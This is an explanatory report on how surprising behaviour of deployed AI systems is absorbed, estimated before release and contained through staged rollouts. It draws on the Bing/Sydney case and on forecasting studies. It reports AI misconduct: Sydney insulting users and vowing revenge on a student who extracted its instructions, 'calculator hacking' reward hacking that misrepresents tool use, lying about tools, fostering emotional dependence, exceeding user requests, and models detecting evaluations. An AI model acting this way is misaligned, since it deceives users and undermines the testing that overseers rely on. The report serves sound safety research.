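# How societies absorb surprising outcomes from widely deployed AI systems

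## What a surprising outcome is and what absorbing it requires

A surprising outcome is an effect of a deployed AI system that its developer and the affected people had not foreseen, or had expected to be much rarer. How much harm it does depends partly on the developer, who can change or withdraw the system, and partly on everyone who has to live with the system in the meantime, including users, schools, hospitals and regulators. An early, well-documented case is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023.

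### Bing in February 2023

The Bing chatbot made its debut on 7 February, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. It ran on technology that included GPT-4, from Microsoft's partner OpenAI. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Only people who had signed up to a waitlist could use the chatbot, but it had more than a million users within two weeks, according to O'Brien (2023) in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*.

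Microsoft's Bing chatbot mostly handled ordinary questions well but sometimes went wrong in long conversations. It repeatedly insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, and then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). Calling itself Sydney, it told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he did not really love his spouse. When he tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, it gave him a sensible list of things to consider and then went back to declaring its love. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) has further examples, including a vow of revenge on a German student who had uncovered some of the chatbot's instructions.

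Both reporters knew they were dealing with software, but both still found the experience disturbing. Roose said he could not sleep. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that this was not a responsible way to release a product to so many people, though he granted that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may lose to a faster competitor. Axios raised a more commercial worry, that people who think a search engine is unhinged will stop trusting its results.

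Microsoft responded quickly with a post on the first week of the preview, *The new Bing & Edge*, which traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions. It said that a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to take on the tone of the person writing to it. Microsoft then capped use at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) is dated 17 February, ten days after the launch. The cap was well below the 15 questions at which trouble began. In a second post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft argued that the cap would have little effect on users, since most found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Many users disagreed. Within days, Microsoft announced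 in *The new Bing and Edge* that it had raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and promised to bring back longer chats.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney that had turned abusive. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature under that codename in India, on earlier models, since late 2020. If the complaint was genuine, a user had encountered the behaviour eleven weeks before the launch, and the complaint either never reached the people who could act on it or did not lead them to act. Some surprises, then, result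 more from failures of communication than from limits on what anyone could know.

### Why developers cannot work it out beforehand

Engineers can find out what an ordinary program will do in a given situation by reading the instructions that cover it, but a language model contains no such instructions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review, explains how training works. The model passes text through layers of connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. Whenever the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The final weights produce useful text, but nobody chose them one by one, and researchers still have a poor understanding of what goes on inside the model. The developer picks the data and the training procedure but doesn't directly specify the behaviour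 that results.

Developers can add written instructions after training, such as the set for Bing that Microsoft calls the metaprompt, but a model's way of responding to instructions is also learned from examples. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists what the model received for each reply: the user's message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results. As a conversation grew longer, more of that input could consist of earlier exchanges, including the model's own replies. Once those exchanges had turned hostile or romantic, the model was predicting how a hostile or romantic text would continue. This would explain why one message about a rake did not redirect Roose's conversation, and why Microsoft cleared the conversation at the end of each capped session.

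Microsoft had already tried the obvious remedy, which is testing. From the late summer of 2022 its staff worked with OpenAI on red teaming GPT-4, in which experts deliberately try to provoke harmful output. Before the preview, another team did several rounds of red teaming on Bing itself, and testers without hostile intent also looked for weaknesses. By April 2023 the company also had a partly automatic method. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, a program simulated the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results using guidelines written for the task. The experts had refined these guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with human ones.

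The templates are the weak point because they cover only the conversations that somebody thought of. Microsoft conceded that red teaming finds particular harms while the public would have "millions of different kinds of conversations". For illustration, if a user chose among only ten kinds of message at every turn, a conversation of 5 turns could take 100,000 forms, and one of 15 turns a million billion. No test programme covers more than a tiny fraction of these. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk afterwards. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. When a model does so, its test results may not be representative even of the kinds of conversation the test covers.

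None of this fully excuses Microsoft. Session length is a single variable to test, and a simulated user can send fifty messages as easily as five. Microsoft wrote that its internal testing would not typically turn up such long sessions, but it could have changed the way it tested then.

### Four routes to surprise

A rare behaviour will occur often if enough people use a system. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, called the Bing episodes "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers, in an NPR story carried by GBH. That comparison is shaky because it sets only the conversations that became known against everyone who had access. If each tester had held one conversation, the 1% that reached 50 messages would have come to 10,000. Leading AI systems now have at least 700 million weekly users, according to Bengio and colleagues. If each of them held one conversation a week, a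 behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a million would occur about 700 times a week, yet a test team that ran 10,000 conversations would have a 99% chance of never seeing it.

People also use systems in ways that nobody planned. Microsoft built a search tool and found testers using it for what the company called "social entertainment", in sessions that occasionally lasted two hours. Microsoft admitted it had not fully envisioned this use. The tool had no engineering fault, but Microsoft had set no limits for using it this way.

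Users can change a system when its developer feeds their messages or ratings back into training. The model's weights move towards whatever people reward or repeat, and tests of the earlier version no longer describe the current one. Something like this happened in 2016 to Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, which soon began producing racist and sexist messages in response to users. Mollman quotes the company's explanation that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns". User ratings may also have contributed to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Bing's drift was different because it built up within one conversation, and starting a new one cleared it.

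Finally, many copies of a system act at once, and they interact with each other and with other software. A hundred human clerks bring different knowledge and temperaments to a task, and these differences create friction that helps them notice mistakes. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point out that a swarm of AI agents (systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks) lacks this friction. They also warn that threats can emerge from interactions between agents whose individual abilities are well understood. Bing was a mild example. Its replies drew on web searches, so news stories about its errors could enter later conversations, and O'Brien's conversation began to sour when Bing complained about press coverage. In a more serious case, one agent could misread an instruction and pass its mistake to hundreds of others, which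 act on it before anyone checks.

### What it means to absorb a shock

If some surprises will always occur despite efforts to prevent them, it matters how well a society can absorb them. This ability is called resilience, a term whose academic use began in ecology. As Simons and colleagues summarise him, C. S. Holling used it in 1973 for a system's ability to absorb change and keep the relationships among its parts as unexpected events continue. A forest that loses many trees in a storm and remains a forest is resilient in this sense. Social scientists later applied the idea to communities, which, unlike forests, can learn from one storm and rearrange their institutions before the next.

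Bengio and colleagues divide dealing with shocks into four functions. Resisting means making a shock less likely or less severe before it comes. Absorbing means keeping critical functions going while it lasts. Recovering means restoring normal working afterwards, and adapting means changing the system so that the next shock does less harm. In their cyberattack examples, a second login step keeps some attackers out. If one gets in, a divided network isolates the infected machines while backup systems keep essential work going. Offline copies then let the victim rebuild without paying a ransom, and a report to a competent body helps others prepare.

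Simons and colleagues fairly warn that "resilience" can become an empty buzzword, and that it can be used to present technology as inevitable while passing responsibility to the people downstream, who must "adjust". A company that asks the public to be resilient to a fault it could have fixed cheaply is shifting the burden onto them. To work out who is responsible for what, we need to separate three things that everyday language treats as one.

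*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) takes the three from disaster research and applies them to AI. A town on a river shows how they differ.

- Its vulnerability is the set of background conditions that make a flood worse: houses on low ground, a single bridge, many frail residents.
- Its coping capacity is what it can bring to bear when the water comes and in the immediate aftermath, such as sirens, boats, a shelter with beds and a crew that can restore the power.
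- Its adaptive capacity is its ability to act over years. Can the council stop construction on the flood plain, move the clinic uphill and pay for a levee?

These categories overlap somewhat. A shortage of hospital beds is both a background condition and a weakness in the emergency response. Gandhi and colleagues considered removing the overlap by defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if nobody responded, but they judged that definition too hard to put into practice. Coping and adapting can also conflict. For example, a town that rebuilds every house exactly where it stood has coped well but has not adapted.

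The same division applies to a chatbot that begins to give bad medical advice. Vulnerability is high where people have no doctor and rely on the chatbot instead. Coping capacity comes from pharmacists and emergency lines that can catch the errors, and adaptive capacity is the power to train more doctors or set rules for medical chatbots. Of the four functions, coping capacity covers absorbing and recovering, while adaptive capacity covers resisting and adapting. Gandhi and colleagues then turn the three components into indicators for whole countries.

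### How the harm adds up

The size of the damage depends on four quantities, and a rough formula connects them:

total harm ≈ use per day × prevalence × harm per occurrence × days until correction

Use per day is the number of responses the system gives each day, and prevalence is the share of those responses in which the behaviour occurs. Use per day multiplied by the number of days the fault is present gives the exposure, the total use during that time. Suppose a system gives 50 million responses a day, one in 100,000 contains the fault, each occurrence costs somebody £10, and the correction takes ten days. The fault would occur 500 times a day and cost £5,000 a day, or £50,000 in all. If the developer had first released the system to only 1% of its users, the total would have been £500. If the correction had also taken two days instead of ten, it would have been £100.

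Because the factors multiply, a developer who doesn't know the prevalence can still limit the harm by reducing the others. Each task in managing surprises mainly affects one or two of the factors.

| Factor | Tasks that act on it | Microsoft's measures in early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Use per day | Releasing in stages; holding a capability back | A waitlist |
| Prevalence | Testing and estimating before release; investigating incidents so that faults do not recur | The five-turn cap, which kept conversations short of the length at which drift began |
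| Harm per occurrence | Preparing institutions; informing the public | Notices that users were dealing with an AI system; links to sources |
| Days until correction | Monitoring after release; containment; incident reporting | Daily changes to the product; the cap on day ten |

The developer has most control over use, prevalence and the time to correction. Harm per occurrence depends heavily on the surrounding society's vulnerability and coping capacity. For example, the same wrong answer about a drug does less damage where a pharmacist checks it.

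Two of the factors are easy to misjudge. The count of days starts at the first occurrence, not the first headline. Microsoft took ten days counting from the launch, but 86 counting from the complaint in India, if that complaint described the same fault. Presumably there were far fewer users for most of those 86 days. Harm per occurrence has to be averaged over the people who actually encounter the behaviour. If a fault appears only in very long conversations, and lonely or distressed people have more of those, an estimate based on the typical user will be too low.

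The formula only tallies harm, and it gives the wrong answer for some kinds, such as irreversible harm. A correction prevents new occurrences but does nothing for someone who has already been killed, and there is no agreed scale for adding that death to a thousand insults. Sometimes no correction will come. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

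The multiplication doesn't work when harm spreads. Suppose that faulty computer code from an AI system gets copied from project to project, so that new cases double every two days. A developer who stops this after five days instead of ten prevents about 85% of the total harm, while the formula would give half. The formula also fails when many occurrences arrive together. A shelter with 200 beds can handle 200 evacuees, but the 201st suffers far greater harm than the others.

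Delayed harm may be the most difficult kind to handle, because it hides the need for a correction. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. If that evidence holds up, the harm on any given day is close to zero, so nobody is alerted and the problem goes uncorrected for longer.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Slow harms of this sort raise an older problem, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not yet know its effects well enough to see what to change. By the time the effects are plain, people and businesses have adapted to the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in the same year that people have the most choice about a technique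 when it is first introduced, a point Simons and colleagues apply to AI agents.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers that closely resembles Collingridge's. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. Collingridge emphasized whether people can still change course, whereas Bengio and colleagues emphasize whether people know enough to justify doing so.

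Hosted AI systems only partly escape the first problem, because the software is easy to change but everything around it becomes hard to change. Microsoft could shorten every Bing conversation in the world in a single day, and no one could change a road network or a power grid that fast. But Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* mentions a backlash on social media against the cap, when the product was less than two weeks old. A hospital that has reorganised its staff around an AI system, or a firm that has stopped training juniors because of one, will have much more to undo.

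The practical answer is to learn about a system's effects while few people use it and its release is easy to reverse. Microsoft tried to do this with its waitlist, though a million people in two weeks is a large first step. O'Brien reported that the company was already bringing the chatbot to smartphones less than a week after its major fixes.

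## Estimating before release how often a behaviour will occur

Developers have to use a sample of responses to estimate how common a fault will be, and the sample is nearly always too small to measure rare faults. If a chatbot does something harmful in one response out of 100,000, for example, 10,000 independent tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. If the chatbot gives a billion responses a day after release, the behaviour will occur about 10,000 times a day.

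### What a clean test can rule out

Call the prevalence p. A single response is free of the behaviour with probability 1 − p, and n independent responses are all free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 responses on average, 10,000 tests have a 9.5% chance of producing it at least once, and 100,000 tests have only a 63% chance. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that safety training, which is meant to make bad responses untypical, also makes them too rare for testers to find.

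Usually the developer faces the problem the other way round. The tests turned up nothing, and the question is how large p could still be. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. In the example, 10,000 clean tests leave a bound of 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the true prevalence and would allow 300,000 occurrences a day. The developer would need 300,000 clean tests to bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a sample of 100,000 conversations, in which a behaviour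 with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

The rule is easy to misuse because it assumes that the tests are independent draws from the conversations users will have. Ten thousand test conversations that a program generates from a hundred templates may give little more information than a hundred independent ones. The rule also assumes that the grader, whether a person or a program, catches every instance. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. A grader that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 will also make a behaviour that occurs in one response in 100,000 look eleven times as common as it is.

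An expert who spends a week red teaming a model until it gives a bad reply has shown that the reply is possible, but not how often it will occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. Developers need both, but only the probability can be used to forecast total harm.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

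Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the share of attempts on which it produces the behaviour. By measuring this for each query, a developer learns how close a small test came to a failure even when it recorded none.

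Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use elicitation probabilities to define several kinds of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which is roughly how well the best attack in a deployment of that size would work. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour:

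1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk is given by the earlier formula with a separate p for each query. It can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour. For example, if 300,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it, the aggregate risk is 95%.

All of these depend on the extreme tail, meaning the few queries that work best. A deployment of 100,000 queries will typically contain a query so effective that only one in 100,000 matches it, and a test of 1,000 queries almost certainly will not. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

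ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test and, for each, note the fraction S of queries that score at least as high. Then they fit a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because high scores are rare. To find the score that only one query in n reaches, they set S to 1/n, which gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and they convert this back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). (The formula in the paper has a minus sign before b, but the line itself implies a plus.)

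In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries and sees no failures. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Under a straight-line extrapolation of the scores, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The best query in 10,000 should then produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60. The developer should therefore expect somebody to find a query that works after an hour of retrying.

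Jones and colleagues expect the line to be straight because they assume that the largest values follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a straight tail on this plot. A theorem about extreme values shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values from many different distributions approach one of three shapes, including the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues support their choice of the Gumbel with an analogy to how model performance improves with training, but they do not prove that it applies, so the case for the method depends on how well it predicts.

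The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for dangerous information about ten chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each, and the researchers used small sets of queries to forecast the worst-query risk in large ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their wider set of worst-query forecasts, some of which used as few as 100 queries, 72% were that close.

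For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries and estimated the tail from it, which they call the log-normal method. Its estimates were off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average (about 250-fold), against 1.7 (about 50-fold) for the Gumbel method. It also underestimated 72% of the time, against 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates matter more for safety because they make a system seem safer than it is. The log-normal method fails because most queries are ordinary, and a curve that fits them well can be badly wrong about the exceptional ones.

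The forecasts missed by 50-fold on average, even though 72% landed within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Many of these misses involved tiny probabilities, because the researchers were measuring the chance of one exact sentence. When they instead counted any reply from Claude 3.5 Haiku that contained a key piece of the instructions, the average error fell to about 1.5-fold. In some cases, no test query produced the behaviour more than half the time but some query in the larger set did, and the forecast correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

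These results date from February 2025 and come from Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now several generations old. The largest simulated deployments had half a million queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but that is far beyond what they tested, and they fitted it to ten data points. Before using the method on a current model, a developer should repeat the 900-to-90,000 test on it.

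More recent papers try to measure small probabilities directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes a more efficient way to estimate how likely a model is to produce harmful output. A standard technique for rare events is to oversample the situations where failures are likely and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of conversations run past 15 turns, and nearly all failures occur in them. A developer can fill half the test with long conversations, fifty times their natural share, and count each failure found there as one fiftieth of a failure. This only helps if someone already suspects that long conversations are more likely to fail.

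### Replaying real conversations

Jones and colleagues had to invent their queries, so their forecasts cannot reflect the mix of things that people actually ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers use records of real conversations. They take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep only the conversation up to and including each message. The model awaiting release then writes the next reply.

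An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the researchers add any that matter to their list. They then freeze the instructions for the grader, a language model, and use the share of replies that fall into each category as the forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast. Freezing the instructions keeps the researchers from mistaking a change in grading for a change in the model's behaviour.

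The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all "Thinking" versions that reason before replying. It tracks 20 categories of behaviour, including forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence, and dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They left out business customers, temporary chats, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts cover only part of what people do with these models.

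Replaying real conversations has a clear advantage over ordinary tests, which models can often recognise. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would therefore have few cues that a simulated conversation is one.

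### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing method for this used "challenging prompts", real messages selected because earlier models had handled them badly. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the simulation on forbidden content, in cases where the real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

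Those percentages represent 12 correct answers out of 13 for the simulation and 7 for the challenging prompts. Three of the prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where the prompts had produced no failures with either the old or the new model and so gave no direction. When the cases where the rate barely moved are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 and the prompts in 16. The simulation still looks better, but by a much smaller margin, and a developer does not know before release which rates will move.

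The actual rates are harder to forecast. Across 60 combinations of behaviour category and model release, the forecasts correlated with the rates found later at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some behaviours are always common and others always rare. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, for example, fabricated facts turned up 322 times per 100,000 replies and extremist content fewer than 5 times. Anyone who assumed that the new model would behave like the old one would also have got that ordering roughly right. The correlation for GPT-5.4, calculated from the paper's figures, is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the old model's rates.

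Williams and colleagues tested this more formally. They preregistered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4, meaning that they filed them, along with the method of scoring, before looking at the results:

- The simulation forecasts rates better than the assumption that nothing will change.
- It forecasts them better than estimates based on the challenging prompts.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

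For the two comparisons, they scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the number of cases they later counted. They filed one set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and a second set from an improved simulation on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods. The p-values below give the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were no better. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

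| Version of the analysis | Simulation against unchanged rates | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The first hypothesis failed. The simulation's predictions were more accurate than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories but slightly less accurate on average. A few common behaviours dominate that average. The simulation did very well on lying about tools, predicting 198 cases per 100,000 when 207 were found, while the previous model's rate was 65. It did badly on fabricated facts, predicting 127 when 322 were found, while the previous model's rate of 268 was much closer. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have been more accurate on average.

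The simulation did better than challenging prompts in six of nine categories. But Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the figures after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they made before the release, when a developer needs them, were not clearly better than either alternative.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the third hypothesis. The threshold of 0.003% comes from a stricter version of the rule of three. A behaviour at that rate should occur about 20 times in a sample of 700,000 conversations, and the chance of fewer than ten cases is about 0.5%. The researchers allowed for up to ten unknown behaviours, which raises the chance of missing at least one to 5%. This calculation assumes that the audit never overlooks a behaviour that occurs ten times or more, and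 the only evidence for that is a single success, which the researchers obtained in hindsight.

### Calculator hacking

That success was with "calculator hacking", a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would use its web browser tool to do a sum and behave as though it had run a search. This is a kind of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do something that earned a good score in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage. The sum may well be right, but the user believes that the model has looked something up. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the real release.

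The behaviour was hard to forecast even though it was already known. GPT-5.2 did it 11 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall by about 85% in GPT-5.4, to 1.7 per 100,000, but it roughly tripled to 35.2. At a billion replies a day, a developer would have expected 17,000 cases a day and seen 352,000.

The researchers traced the error by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the openings then matched real use exactly, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst miss would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the software that serves real users, and they say they have since fixed it. A behaviour involving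 a browser tool is plausibly prone to this kind of error, because the simulation has to reproduce the tool as well as the conversation. The researchers report no later ChatGPT forecast that would show whether the fix worked.

Calculator hacking was the largest miss but not the only worrying one. For replies that encourage emotional dependence on the chatbot, the simulation predicted 10.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 32.1, up from 12.6 with the previous model. Conventional testing did not reveal the increase either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes tests in which a simulated user holds a long, difficult conversation about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. GPT-5.4 outperformed earlier models on all of these "dynamic mental health evaluations", which appear to include emotional reliance, but a model can improve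 in the hardest conversations and still get worse across millions of ordinary ones.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts for forbidden content were too low in eight of the eleven categories, too high in two and exact in one. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, with tail errors "roughly 10x larger".

### Agents and outside auditors

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each call depends on files and services that have since changed. A developer also cannot safely run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent. At first, a judge asked to pick the real transcript from a pair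 picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI now relies on this approach for its most capable models. In September 2026 it reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In it, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation compares the two models, but it doesn't establish how often either will misbehave with customers.

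Outsiders cannot check any of this against OpenAI's private data, but they can use the same method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.4-fold, against 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent data, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. This accuracy does not extend to agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, which the old chats hardly contain. An independent auditor could therefore use public data to check a claim about harassment, but not one about what an agent does with somebody's files.

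### What neither method covers

Both methods have trouble with very rare events. OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just under that limit would occur almost 5,000 times a day. The line that Jones and colleagues draw can be used to estimate rarer behaviours, but only those that somebody has already thought to test.

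Larger samples will not help predict behaviour in new kinds of use. The simulation replays what people asked the previous model, and people do not ask for things they know a model cannot do. Microsoft would not have found a two-hour session of social entertainment by replaying every query in Bing's history, because people had no reason to hold one with a search engine. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness when a model gains a substantially new ability. Even with the same model, the rate for the median category varied more from week to week than it did between one release and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the product during that time.

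Measuring one reply at a time misses slow effects on people. A student could get a correct and polite answer to every homework question for a year and learn very little, yet a grader would find nothing wrong with any of the answers. The category for emotional dependence comes closest to measuring a slow harm, but it counts replies that encourage dependence rather than people who have become dependent. Finding those people requires following the same users over time, ideally alongside similar people who don't use the system.

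Deliberate misuse is hard to forecast because attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues fixed the queries in their experiments in advance, whereas real attackers rephrase after a refusal and share what works. Once somebody posts it online, a successful query that only one attacker in 100,000 would have thought of can become the one that many try first, and the forecast no longer applies. The GPT-5.4 system card reports tests with simulated attackers who probe and escalate over several turns. These tests measure how well the model resists attack, but they can't be used to estimate how many people will attack it.

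Some harms are visible only in aggregate. Suppose a rumour starts about a bank, and a million worried customers ask a chatbot what to do. It gives them all the same cautious advice, to move their savings elsewhere until things are clearer. No grader would flag any of these replies, but together they could cause a bank run. To anticipate the run, a developer would have to model the bank and its customers, and replayed conversations and elicitation probabilities contain no information about them.

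### What a release decision may infer from a clean result

A test that finds no cases of a behaviour shows only that the behaviour, as a particular grader recognises it, is probably rarer than some figure in traffic that resembles the sample. This is useful if the developer states the figure and multiplies it by the expected use. For a system that gives a billion replies a day, finding no cases in 100,000 replies means there could still be 30,000 cases a day. That daily figure is a much better basis for a decision than the reassuring report that no cases were found. Whether 30,000 cases are acceptable depends on how each one affects somebody. That number may be tolerable if the behaviour is a pointless request for confirmation, but it clearly isn't if the behaviour is encouragement to commit suicide.

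A forecast above zero needs a margin for error, and the record so far suggests a generous one. If a release would be unacceptable at ten times the predicted rate, the decision should not rest on the prediction alone. OpenAI made suitably modest use of its early forecasts, mainly to check for sharp deterioration, which would have led it to investigate further. For example, the GPT-5.4 system card estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, leaving about 47 violations per 100,000, before counting any other safeguards. Finding a deterioration doesn't always prevent a release. Before it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that the model was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users had asked for in coding tasks, but it went ahead on the grounds that the absolute rates were low.

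Test results may also be less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests of Astra considerably less useful. The rule of three does not correct for this problem, however many clean replies there are. Developers also should not override a specific warning from a person because the figures are good, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

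Developers can also use the bound to help decide how large a release should be. If testing finds no cases in 100,000 replies, a system that gives a million replies a day could produce up to about 30 cases daily, which a small team can investigate individually. If a million real replies then pass without a case, the bound falls to 3 in a million, as long as the automated monitors would have caught one.

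## Releasing a system in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to successively larger groups and decides before each step whether to continue. Tests before release measure rare behaviours poorly, so the first users are in effect part of the test. Releasing in stages keeps that group small until someone has had time to look at the results.

### The procedure

A typical sequence starts with the developer's own staff, who use the new version in their daily work. Invited outside testers come next, then a small share of ordinary users (perhaps 1%), then larger shares, and finally everyone. The developer should pick the small share at random. Staff and invited testers know they are testing and tend to be more technical than most people, so the random share is the first group likely to react as the whole public would. The developer can also compare this group with the users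 who are still on the old version in the same week.

The developer should settle four things in writing before each step:

- **A minimum waiting time.** It should depend on how much use the new version needs before a fault would show up, as well as on the calendar.
- **Named measures.** These could include complaints per million users, the share of replies that an automated grader flags, and the written impressions of expert testers.
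- **A stopping rule.** It states which results end the expansion, and whether the developer then freezes the rollout or goes back to the old version.
- **A person who can stop.** This person must be reachable at weekends and must not need permission from whoever is running the launch.

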